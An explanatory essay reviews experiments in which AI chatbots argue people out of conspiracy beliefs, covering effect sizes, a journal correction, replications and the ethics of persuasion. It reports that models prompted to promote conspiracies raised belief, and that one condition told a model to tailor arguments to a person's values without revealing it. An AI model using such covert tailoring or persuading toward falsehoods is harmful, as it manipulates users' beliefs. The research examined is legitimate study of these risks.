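# AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs: when does persuasion toward truth respect autonomy?

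## Why are AI conversations about conspiracy theories a test of good influence?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, September 2024), describes a study in which Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it in writing with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The main analyses cover 2,044 believers, according to the researchers' data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which they corrected in September 2026. Psychologists have since studied how such conversations work and whether the same method can spread false beliefs. The results also bear on the older philosophical question of when it is acceptable to set out to change another person's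 mind.

One participant believed that aliens had appeared at a shopping mall in Miami. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) printed the exchange. The participant's main evidence was that every officer in the city seemed to have turned up for what the media called a fight among juveniles. The participant also cited a video of what looked like an alien, and rated the claim at 78 on a scale from 0 to 100.

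The chatbot granted that the police presence was puzzling and then offered ordinary explanations. Police often send many officers to a crowded place in case a situation gets worse. Anyone can doctor a video, and a costume or a shadow can look strange on film. A real alien visit would have drawn worldwide attention. The participant objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by police, yet nobody was arrested, and asked why the place was so lit up. The chatbot answered that bright lights help officers see what is going on, and that police sometimes detain a person briefly and let them go. It also cited Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the most likely. The participant agreed that it had probably been an overblown altercation, and later added, "Pretty amazed you were able to change my mind by your responses." The participant's second rating was 12.

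That drop, from 78 to 12, is several times the average. The chatbot used almost no facts about that night in Miami. It argued from how police forces and cameras usually work, and most of its explanations were possibilities. A reader could see this as a decent lesson in weighing evidence, or could wonder why such tentative explanations changed anyone's mind so much.

### Conspiracy theories, language models and system prompts

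A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful people secretly plotted to bring something about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, define it more fully as a claim that two or more actors have coordinated in secret to achieve some outcome, and that their plot is of public interest but not public knowledge. Neither definition requires the theory to be false. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, point out that corporate and political elites have repeatedly conspired against the public, and that conspiracy theories help to expose them. About 1% of participants in the 2024 study named a plot that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Far more named theories about the Kennedy assassination, hidden aliens, COVID-19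 or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the theories that people bring to these studies are false, so lowering belief in them usually moves people toward the truth, but it misleads people when the theory is correct.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model made by OpenAI. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives, and the better ones do this well enough to hold a conversation. Developers steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see.

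In the 2024 study, the first line of the system prompt told the model that its goal was to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory in question. The prompt also included the participant's rating, and the conversation opened with the participant's own written reasons. The model was to use simple language and let people "reflect on, and change, their beliefs". That wording is slightly odd, since it calls for reflection but fixes the outcome in advance. The prompt did not tell the model to stick to accurate claims, and it made no exception for theories that were true. The researchers did tell participants that they would be talking to an AI.

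### How to read the experiments

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, called the focal belief, and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which took a little over eight minutes on average, and rated the same sentence again. The analysis left out anyone whose first rating was below 50.

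A point is one unit on this scale and is easy to confuse with a percentage. Someone whose score falls from 80 to 64 has dropped 16 points, which is 20% of their starting score.

A second rating can be lower than the first for reasons unrelated to the conversation. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and some may soften simply because a researcher has asked them twice. The researchers therefore divided participants at random. About 60% discussed their focal belief with the model, while a control group of the other 40% talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, temperament, and other traits nobody measured. If one group's ratings then change much more than the other's, the topic of conversation is the likely cause.

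Chance can still produce a gap between two groups, so researchers report a confidence interval. In the second of the study's two experiments, as first published, belief fell 12.3 points further among people who had discussed their focal belief than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.1 to 14.7. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. This interval is fairly narrow and well away from zero. For the few people in the same experiment whose focal belief was a real plot, the estimate was a rise of 6.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. That range is too wide to show whether the chatbot raised their belief, lowered it or had no effect.

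Researchers in this field also often report Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 12.3-point effect had a *d* of 0.79, which implies a standard deviation of about 15.6 points.

Cohen's *d* lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it can also make similar effects look different. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a conversation aimed at lowering belief did so by 12.1 points, practically the same amount, but their equivalent of *d* was 1.06. They had asked people for theories they felt uncertain about, so the starting ratings were closer together, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a bigger number. Comparing points is safer when two studies both use the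 0 to 100 scale.

### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

Costello told Bittel, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, and that they went back and checked all the data.

They had reason to expect less, since the dominant view in the field was that people hold conspiracy theories largely because the theories meet psychological needs. Douglas and colleagues sort the motives into three kinds: wanting to understand events and be certain about them, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. In experiments, belief in conspiracy theories rises when researchers make people feel unable to control outcomes and falls when researchers restore their sense of control. Low-status groups and people on the losing side of politics are more likely to endorse such theories.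 A later review, *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs* (2023), reports that conspiracy beliefs are linked to discomfort with uncertainty and, in most studies, to a need for definite answers.

Rand summed up the consensus for Walsh, in *MIT study*, as the view that people are motivated to ignore evidence against conspiracy beliefs because the beliefs meet a psychological need. The beliefs also looked stable. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites a project that surveyed the same people monthly for seven months. Differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in conspiracy belief, which leaves little for change within a person over time.

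People who believe a conspiracy theory can also treat any attempt to refute it as part of the cover-up, and the institution behind the attempt as an accomplice, as O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) note in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*. Their systematic review of 25 studies with 7,179 participants found that most interventions did not work. Counterarguments had mixed results and in some circumstances strengthened the belief. The best results came from teaching critical thinking or putting people in an analytical frame of mind, neither of which rebuts a particular theory. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) still described the overall evidence on interventions as "modest and mixed".

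A need may explain why someone adopted a conspiracy belief, but that is weak grounds for concluding that a good argument can't change their mind. Douglas and colleagues also found little sign that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that draw people to them. Exposure to these theories tends to make people feel less in control, so the beliefs may provide little of the comfort that supposedly makes them resistant to evidence.

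Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier rebuttals had not addressed the evidence believers found convincing. Committed believers often know a great deal about their subject, much of it wrong, and a sceptic who knows less can struggle to answer them. Two people who believe the same theory may also rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can be entirely correct without addressing a given person's reason for believing. A language model can draw on a very broad range of information to answer the exact points someone raises. "Much of the time, people just didn't have the right information," Costello said in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), where he also described the older research as largely observational. That description is a little unfair to the experiments on control. But few researchers had tried answering each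 believer's own evidence, which would hardly have been practical before language models.

This dispute in psychology matters for the ethics of persuasion. If people held these beliefs only for comfort, an effective persuader would have to address that need, perhaps by reassuring or flattering them, and the facts would make little difference. But if people drop the beliefs because someone has finally answered their reasons, the persuader has treated them as capable of judging an argument.

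### What makes the case hard

Philosophers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can assess, from manipulation, which bypasses or exploits their judgement, although accounts differ on what makes an influence manipulative. Manipulation threatens epistemic autonomy, which is a person's ability to form beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves, together with their standing to do so, meaning that other people ought to leave the assessment to them.

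Douglas and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates what a loss of autonomy can look like. People who read material in favour of conspiracy theories came to believe the theories more. They did not notice the change, and they misremembered their earlier views as identical to their new ones. The Miami participant, by contrast, knew their views had changed and could say why. Noticing a change is a good sign, though people can notice one and still be wrong about its cause.

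The 2024 conversations have much in their favour. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to check the 128 claims the model made in a sample of them, and the fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. The drop in belief lasted longer than one would expect from a passing mood or a wish to please the experimenter. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study and could argue back, as the one in the Miami exchange did.

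Other features of these conversations would make most people uneasy if they didn't know the subject was conspiracy theories. An organisation writes a program solely to change what people believe. The program uses what each person thinks, how strongly and why, to tailor its arguments. It replies at a length and speed that no human opponent could match, and it never tires. Tailoring is harmless in many settings. A doctor who answers a patient's particular worry is probably showing more respect than one who hands over a leaflet. But fraudsters also tailor what they say to the person in front of them.

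The conversations are a useful test because they remove the usual objections to propaganda, that it is false or that it harms the people who believe it. The model's claims were largely accurate, and most participants ended up closer to the truth. Any remaining objection has to be about something else, such as the fixed goal or how the model used information about the person. People who approve of the conversations also have to explain whether they approve of how the model argued or only of the fact that it was right.

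That leaves two questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether this influence was acceptable, which depends on what the participants knew, what the model gave them to assess, and how free they were to reject it. The second is whether the ability behind the influence is safe. Even a perfect record in the 2024 conversations would tell us little about that, because the researchers chose the direction of the argument in a line of the system prompt, and someone else can write a different line. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told models to argue for conspiracy theories, participants' belief in them increased.

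## What did the 2024 experiments find, and does the result stand?

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments in early 2024. The second largely repeated the first but fixed some weaknesses. In Study 1, in January, participants rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories, such as those about Princess Diana's death and the moon landings, before writing about a theory they found credible. Of those who got that far, 72.2% counted as believers. That is higher than earlier estimates for the American public, and the researchers worried that the list had put theories into people's minds. For Study 2, in February and March, they dropped the list and explained what conspiracy theories are before asking whether participants found any compelling. They also disabled pasting to stop participants from submitting answers written by a chatbot. In this study, 64.6% counted as believers.

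From there, participants in both studies described their evidence, GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief, and participants rated the summary before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to word the summary so that the participant would agree with it, and in Study 2, 90.6% of participants accepted it as accurate. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. It could not search the web, so it drew only on its training. The researchers asked the Study 1 participants for new ratings ten days and two months later.

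### How far belief fell

In Study 1, as first published, belief in the focal theory fell 16.8 points more among people who argued about it with the model than in the control group (95% CI 13.8 to 19.7, Cohen's *d* = 1.15). In Study 2, the difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79).

The better-known figure of 20% expresses the same results as a share of participants' starting belief. In Study 1, belief fell by 21.4% among participants who discussed their theory and by 1.0% in the control group. In Study 2, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%, respectively. Believers in Study 1 started at about 84, so a 20% drop is about 17 points.

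The 20% figure doesn't measure how many believers gave up their theory, which Costello and colleagues counted separately. In Study 1, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. That is a large difference for eight minutes of conversation, but nearly three-quarters of the people who had discussed their theory still thought it at least as likely to be true as false.

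The subject of the theory made little difference. The researchers sorted the theories into twelve common types, and belief fell reliably for eleven of them. It fell by 10.6 points among people who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points among those with theories about COVID-19, though one might expect people to resist changing their minds on both subjects.

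The effect depended more on how much the theory mattered to the person. Among people who gave it the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, the effect was 5.84 points, with an interval from 0.33 to 11.35. According to the paper's abstract, the treatment worked "even among participants with deeply entrenched beliefs". The data from this group only just support that claim, because the interval almost reaches zero. The evidence is firmer for people who endorsed nearly all of the fifteen theories on the opening list, whose belief in their own theory fell by 9.1 points. Belief also fell further among people who had more trust in AI or public institutions.

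The model wrote the sentence that participants rated, so if it included some of a person's evidence, a lower rating might only mean that the person had conceded a detail. Costello and colleagues could partly answer this objection using the opening list of fifteen theories, which had fixed wording and which participants rated before writing anything. For 303 people in Study 1, the focal belief closely matched a theory on the list, and belief in that theory fell by 12.0 points relative to the control group. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) later tested the objection directly. Some participants rated a sentence stripped of their evidence, and others gave their first rating before describing their evidence. The effect persisted with both changes.

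### Other beliefs and intentions

The conversations also slightly lowered belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in the fifteen listed theories, excluding any that matched the focal belief, fell by 3.1 points after a debunking conversation and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Most participants doubted many of these theories to begin with, so their average belief could not fall much. When Costello and colleagues counted only the theories each person had initially believed, average belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group.

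Ratings also fell in the control group, where nobody had argued with participants about any conspiracy theory, because high ratings usually drop somewhat when people are asked again. The effect of the conversation is only the difference between the two groups.

Study 2 also asked people what they intended to do. After a debunking conversation, they were 0.39 standard deviations more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and 0.42 standard deviations more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The second change may not be wholly welcome, because the question did not separate ignoring believers from arguing with them. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory was low from the start and did not fall reliably.

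The researchers also tried to measure behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write each participant a petition against the participant's own theory, then asked the participant to sign it. The model did this badly. For one person who believed that the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. Only 199 of 404 petitions opposed the theory at all, according to a majority of the crowd workers who checked them, and the researchers dropped the measure. The study therefore has no evidence about behaviour beyond what people said they would do.

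### Were the model's claims true?

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from the AI's debunking conversations true (99.2%) and found no liberal or conservative slant in any of them. The check was small, though. The claims came from example conversations on each of the 11 main topics, out of more than a thousand conversations, and Costello and colleagues chose the examples as representative instead of drawing them at random. Even with a random sample, one fault in 128 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. The fact-checker also rated claims one at a time, so the check can't show whether a conversation gave a fair picture overall.

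Most of the theories in the 2024 study concerned old events that people have written about extensively, which makes the task easier for a language model. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method within days of two attacks, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated the killing. Excluding those conversations made no substantive difference to the immediate results. But the mistake is alarming for anyone thinking of using such a chatbot during a crisis, because it could start a new rumour.

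### Two months later

The word "durably" in the 2024 paper's title is based on Study 1 alone, because the researchers did not follow up with participants in Study 2. In Study 1, average belief in the focal theory was practically the same two months after the conversation as immediately after it. The estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval of a little over two points in either direction, so a large rebound is unlikely among the people who came back.

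Of the 774 people in the original analysis, 631 answered the follow-up after 10 days and 529 after two months. Costello and colleagues found that people who stayed and people who left had started out with similar beliefs, and that the two experimental groups lost people at the same rate. The people who left could still have gone back to their theory, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone missing had returned to their original rating. The effect was still 12.7 points.

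The paper describes that check as covering the 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up, but its methods section reports that about 32% were missing at two months. The discrepancy doesn't threaten the conclusion. Even on the harsh assumption that the missing 32% had relapsed completely, the average effect would still be roughly 11 points if the rest had kept the full 16.8.

The effect on undiscussed theories also lasted. Among those that participants had believed at the start, the gap between the two groups was still 5.3 points after two months. No one measured beliefs after that, so we don't know whether the change lasts for a year, or whether it persists after people watch new conspiracy videos and talk with friends who still believe.

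### The expression of concern and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper. Journals use such notices, which are much milder than retractions, to warn readers about possible problems while the editors investigate.

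Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had learned that some of the paper's values were hard to reproduce from the public data. They investigated and reported two faults to the journal. The analysis had not applied the participant exclusion rules as the paper described them, and an error in merging code had added spliced-together rows to the public dataset. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis of the raw data and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice.

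Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello's prediction that "None of the findings or conclusions will change." Phelan, communications director of the *Science* journals, told Retraction Watch that the researchers had brought the issues to the journal themselves a month earlier, and that the issues were unrelated to criticism posted on the discussion site PubPeer soon after publication.

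The sample sizes were already inconsistent in the accepted manuscript. It gives samples of 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327, but its abstract mentions 2,190 believers. In Study 2, the gender counts add up to only 1,407, almost exactly what remains of 1,553 after removing the 9.4% of people who said the model had summarised their belief wrongly. The manuscript says the researchers excluded those people, so the larger number seems to include participants they meant to leave out. This may be one of the inconsistencies behind the notice, though the notice doesn't give that much detail.

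In September 2026 Costello and colleagues replaced the public data. The corrected files contain 748 screened participants from Study 1 and 1,346 from Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The paper reported robust standard errors, which allow for answers varying more among some people than others, but the original code used a simpler kind for the main results, and the correction keeps it. This choice changes the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. For willingness to join protests, the correction uses only the second wave of Study 2, because the question in the first wave did not make clear which side the protest was on.

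The archive's summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted for two months and occurred across many theories and in people with entrenched beliefs. The recalculated estimates are in a companion package on Zenodo, a public repository for research materials. The 16.8- and 12.3-point figures therefore date from before the correction, and anyone citing them should say so.

The faults are unlikely to have produced the main result. The corrected analysis has 146 fewer people than the original abstract claimed, or about 7%. Losing that many could shift an average by a point or two, but it could erase a 12-point gap only if the lost records were very unusual. The correction does reduce confidence in the details, especially in results for small subgroups, such as the 5.84-point result for the most committed believers, because a few misplaced records can matter there.

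### Replications

Repeating an experiment with new data is the best protection against an error in the original dataset. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Retraction Watch's article gives no sample sizes or effects, so the experiments support the direction of the finding more than its size. They matter because the original researchers were not involved, whereas Costello is an author of several of the larger follow-ups.

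Those follow-ups have changed the model, the participants and the type of theory. For the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used the newer model GPT-5.2 with 903 believers, including a control group of 203, and again found that the conversations reduced belief. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers committed to a plan of analysis in advance, with 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic theory. Some discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the others were in one of two control conditions. Belief fell substantially, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. Prejudice is a plausible reason for holding such theories, so this was a harder test than most.

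In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied another group with an obvious motive to resist. Before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's claims lowered confidence in those claims, compared with both a neutral conversation and a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among those who had believed most strongly. In the original study, beliefs changed less when the theory was important to the person, but importance is different from strength of belief, since someone can be certain of a theory without caring much about it.

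The effect was smaller for breaking news. Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 789 people 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Of these, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the attack. Half the participants discussed it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a quarter read a list of established facts, and a quarter debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the pet debate, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 6.95 points (*d* = 0.38). Among 1,042 believers after Kirk's murder, the reduction was 7.48 points (*d* = 0.37).

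A shortage of evidence to argue from probably explains part of the difference from 2024, but the experiments also counted people differently. The 2024 analysis excluded anyone who started below 50. The Trump analysis included people whose comments were only possibly conspiratorial, and they started at 48.5 on average, so their belief had less room to fall. The researchers also counted anyone who quit midway as unchanged. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, compared with 3 who quit the pet debate and none who quit reading the fact list. Perhaps some of the 32 disliked being contradicted. If so, analyzing only the people who finished would have overstated the chatbot's effect, and the researchers were right to count the quitters as unchanged.

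The researchers also put their chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot, which drew over 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the answers of those who finished a conversation and allowed researchers to use their data. About 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 17% were more certain, and 23% had not changed. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to rate certainty at 100 both before and after. The site had no control group, so it is unclear how much certainty would have fallen anyway, though Dollman calls the result a replication. Some visitors were also joking or testing the bot. Still, the figures show that average certainty can fall even when a sizeable minority report becoming more convinced.

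### Is the effect large?

Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz that combined 273 estimates from studies of ways to reduce conspiracy beliefs. The average effect was 0.16 on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's *d*. Taken at face value, the 2024 effects of 0.79 and 1.15 are about five and seven times as large.

That comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. Many earlier studies tested arguments against a particular theory on samples that included people who had never believed it, and so had little belief to lose. Others tried to protect people against theories they had not yet encountered. The 2024 study selected believers, which also inflates *d* by narrowing the spread of starting ratings. The Trump experiment shows how much the spread matters. Belief in the theory as people had put it in their own words fell by 6.95 points, and agreement with a general statement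 that there had been a cover-up fell by 6.96. Yet the first drop gives a *d* of 0.38 and the second only 0.27, because answers to the general statement varied more. With that wider spread, the 12.3-point drop in Study 2 would have a *d* of about 0.5, which is still three times the average in the meta-analysis.

A fairer comparison tests the conversation and a fact list on the same people. In the assassination experiments, the list had 15 checked items with citations to news organisations, much like what a careful newspaper might publish. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that the conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the attempt on Trump, and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death. Subtracting these differences from the conversation's total effects shows that the list lowered belief by only about one point. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about people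 who quit the Trump experiment, the researchers could no longer be sure that the conversation was more effective than the list. In the larger Kirk experiment, it remained more effective even under those assumptions.

So the chatbot does considerably better than the usual alternative. Someone whose belief falls from 84 to 67 still thinks the theory is probably true, but shifts of 7 to 17 points could matter a good deal across a large population if people have the conversations.

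### Were participants just being polite?

The control group doesn't rule out a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. People who have just spent eight minutes hearing why a theory is wrong can easily guess which way their second rating should go, while people who have been chatting about firefighters can't.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues reply that earlier research found demand effects to be negligible in anonymous online experiments, and that after a month or two people would hardly remember what the researchers had wanted. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker for the 2024 study, because its follow-ups asked about the same theory again. That could remind people of the conversation and their earlier answers, and someone who likes to appear consistent might repeat a polite answer.

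Questions about a different event are a better test because they give less of a hint about which answers the researchers want. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. The researchers surveyed people about that incident, including 270 of the believers from their first experiment. Those who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of expecting the truth to be hidden from most people, a difference that is difficult to explain as lingering politeness.

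The Kirk experiment had a similar follow-up after an attack on a church in Michigan, and this time the researchers had planned the follow-up in advance. The earlier conversation made no difference to conspiracy beliefs about the attack. It seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but adjusting for who had come back to answer reduced the estimate to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that people apply their new scepticism to later events is therefore mixed.

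In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were lowering their ratings to please, the warning should have made them lower the ratings further, but the effect was about as large as without it. This isn't conclusive, because the aim may have been obvious to everyone anyway. But people would have to keep lowering their ratings out of politeness for two months, even for theories nobody had mentioned, so real persuasion is the simpler explanation.

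### Who took part

Nearly all of the evidence comes from Americans who answer surveys for money. In the 2024 experiments, they also had to pass attention checks and show that they could write coherently, and in Study 2 they couldn't take part on a phone. These participants may be unusually willing to read several hundred words of counterargument.

The effect evidently doesn't depend on one pool of practised survey-takers. Costello and colleagues ran a small test through Lucid, a supplier whose respondents resemble the general public more closely but pay less attention. Of the 901 people who started, only 211 passed the checks, and 101 of those were believers. Their belief fell by 11 points, close to the main result, but this test had no control group. They also reported more trust in AI afterwards than before. *Dialogues on Democracy* is stronger evidence because Hopkins and colleagues recruited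 their 1,802 Republicans through the same supplier and included control groups.

Neither study reached people who organise their lives around a conspiracy theory, such as those who join groups or go to events, and the 2024 paper lists them as an open question. A related problem is that people outside a study must choose to start the conversation without the payment that participants received. The public website gives some idea of who does. Dollman found that the vast majority of visitors left without finishing. Of those who reported a party preference, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican, and more of the users had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman suspects that these are the people most worth studying.

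## What in the conversation changes people's minds?

In these conversations, the model offers counterevidence and responds to the specific evidence the person gave. It is also polite and often starts by granting that the person's suspicions make sense. Some people regard a machine as neutral or unusually well informed, and the model makes claims faster than anyone could check them. Any of these features might lower belief, but a person who gives in because a computer disagreed, or because the replies were too long to argue with, uses much less judgement than one persuaded by a good rebuttal.

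Costello and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper that they could not confirm how the conversations changed people's minds, since every conversation mixed argument with social cues. They thought evidence was the most likely cause, partly because the change lasted at least two months. According to a well-known theory of persuasion, changes of mind last when people think arguments through but soon fade when people respond to superficial cues. The lasting change is suggestive at best, though, because a person can remember a statistic that long without ever having examined it.

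### Removing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment to try to separate the explanations. They randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. One version repeated the 2024 procedure, and each of the others changed one feature. The last column of the table leaves out people who started at exactly 50.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) | Share who ended below 50 |
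|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Inform only | They asked the model to explain the evidence instead of persuading | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Brief | They asked for replies as short as possible | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Debate | They told participants to expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Warning | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
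| General statement | They left the participant's evidence out of the sentence that participants rated | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Early rating | They took the first rating before participants gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No facts | They barred the model from using evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect. The researchers told GPT-4 not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but still to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion instead. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 11 September. An earlier version of the paper, whose 2025 abstract gives a sample of 1,297, reported a "null effect", but the 2026 version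 reports a small drop in belief. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group of the paper's second experiment.

When the researchers dropped the instruction to persuade and asked the model for "accurate information about the state of the evidence", belief fell just as far. This inform-only result is the most interesting one for the ethics because the fixed goal of changing someone's mind, one of the more troubling features of the 2024 design, may be unnecessary. But the instructions weren't neutral about the answer. In them, the researchers still described the belief as a conspiracy theory and asked the model to explain which claims were true or false and what that implied about the theory as a whole.

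These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half the standard effect. The experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on any one of these features, but each of the other changes may still have mattered a little. The data are even compatible with the warning reducing the effect by slightly more than half.

### Politeness, length and the chance to reply

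Costello and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, score the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, such as building rapport or citing credible sources. When they had asked GPT-4 only to inform people or to be brief, it cut most of the friendly material but kept the evidence, and the conversations worked as well as the standard ones. In the no-facts version, GPT-4 built as much rapport as in the standard one, but most of the effect disappeared. Warmth is therefore a poor explanation for the effect. Rand had already told Nieman Lab that "the politeness isn't key", though he bet that an outright rude chatbot would do worse.

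The amount the model says doesn't explain much either. The brief version cut the model's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and its factual claims from 26 to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. But 18 claims over three replies is a lot, and nobody tested only two or three claims. Quantity may also matter more on other subjects. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment on British political issues in which the most effective instruction was to persuade with large quantities of facts and evidence.

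In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, some participants read a single message from GPT-5.2 that addressed their reasons for believing, without being able to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation. The message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the persuasion evidently happens even when participants cannot argue back, although their freedom to do so is a reassuring feature of the original design.

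### What the "facts" were

The paper's title, "Just the facts," is too narrow, and "Just the arguments" would be more accurate. In the no-facts version, the researchers removed reasoning and alternative explanations along with facts, so they can't tell which of these changed people's minds. In the Miami exchange, for instance, the chatbot relied mainly on ordinary explanations.

The model averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation in the no-facts version and about 13 in the others, for example that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. But almost a quarter of all the distinct claims in the experiment did not help settle whether a theory was true, such as the claim that doctors at the same Dallas hospital had received both Kennedy and Oswald. A reader may still find such details impressive.

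Belief fell further when the model's first message contained more direct rebuttal (4.9 points per standard deviation) or more references to credible sources and expert consensus (3.2 points). Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with the result. Telling people what experts think gives them someone to defer to, which can be a good reason to change one's mind but is a different reason from seeing what is wrong with an argument. These findings are also correlations, and a theory with plenty of evidence against it may be both easier for the model to rebut and easier for a person to give up.

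Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. However, the researchers had asked what "about the AI's comments" they found persuasive, which makes answers about content more likely. People whose belief had not fallen complained that the evidence was thin and that the AI was biased.

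The conversation moved people who had already heard many counterarguments no less than it moved others. This fits less well with the idea that believers had simply lacked the right information, because these people should have had less to learn. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need to hear the right counterevidence, which is possible, but they didn't ask which arguments people had heard before. In the first 2024 experiment, people who said they revise their beliefs in light of evidence moved further, by 3.7 points for each standard deviation on this trait, but the researchers measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation. In their own Bayesian analysis, the data were about equally likely with or without such a link.

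### Tailoring to reasons and tailoring to values

A persuader can tailor a message to someone's reasons for a belief or to what that person cares about. A reply to their reasons gives them something to assess, but adjusting the pitch to what they care about may make the message succeed without making it any better supported.

*Dialogues on Democracy* compared two versions of a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo among Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election, and found no significant difference between them. In one version, the model addressed the participant's claims about the election. In the other, it also received a summary of what the participant had written about their values, and was told to work these into its arguments but not to "make it obvious" that it knew them. A third group talked with a model that called the belief wrong without giving reasons. Hopkins,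 Costello and colleagues give the details in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*.

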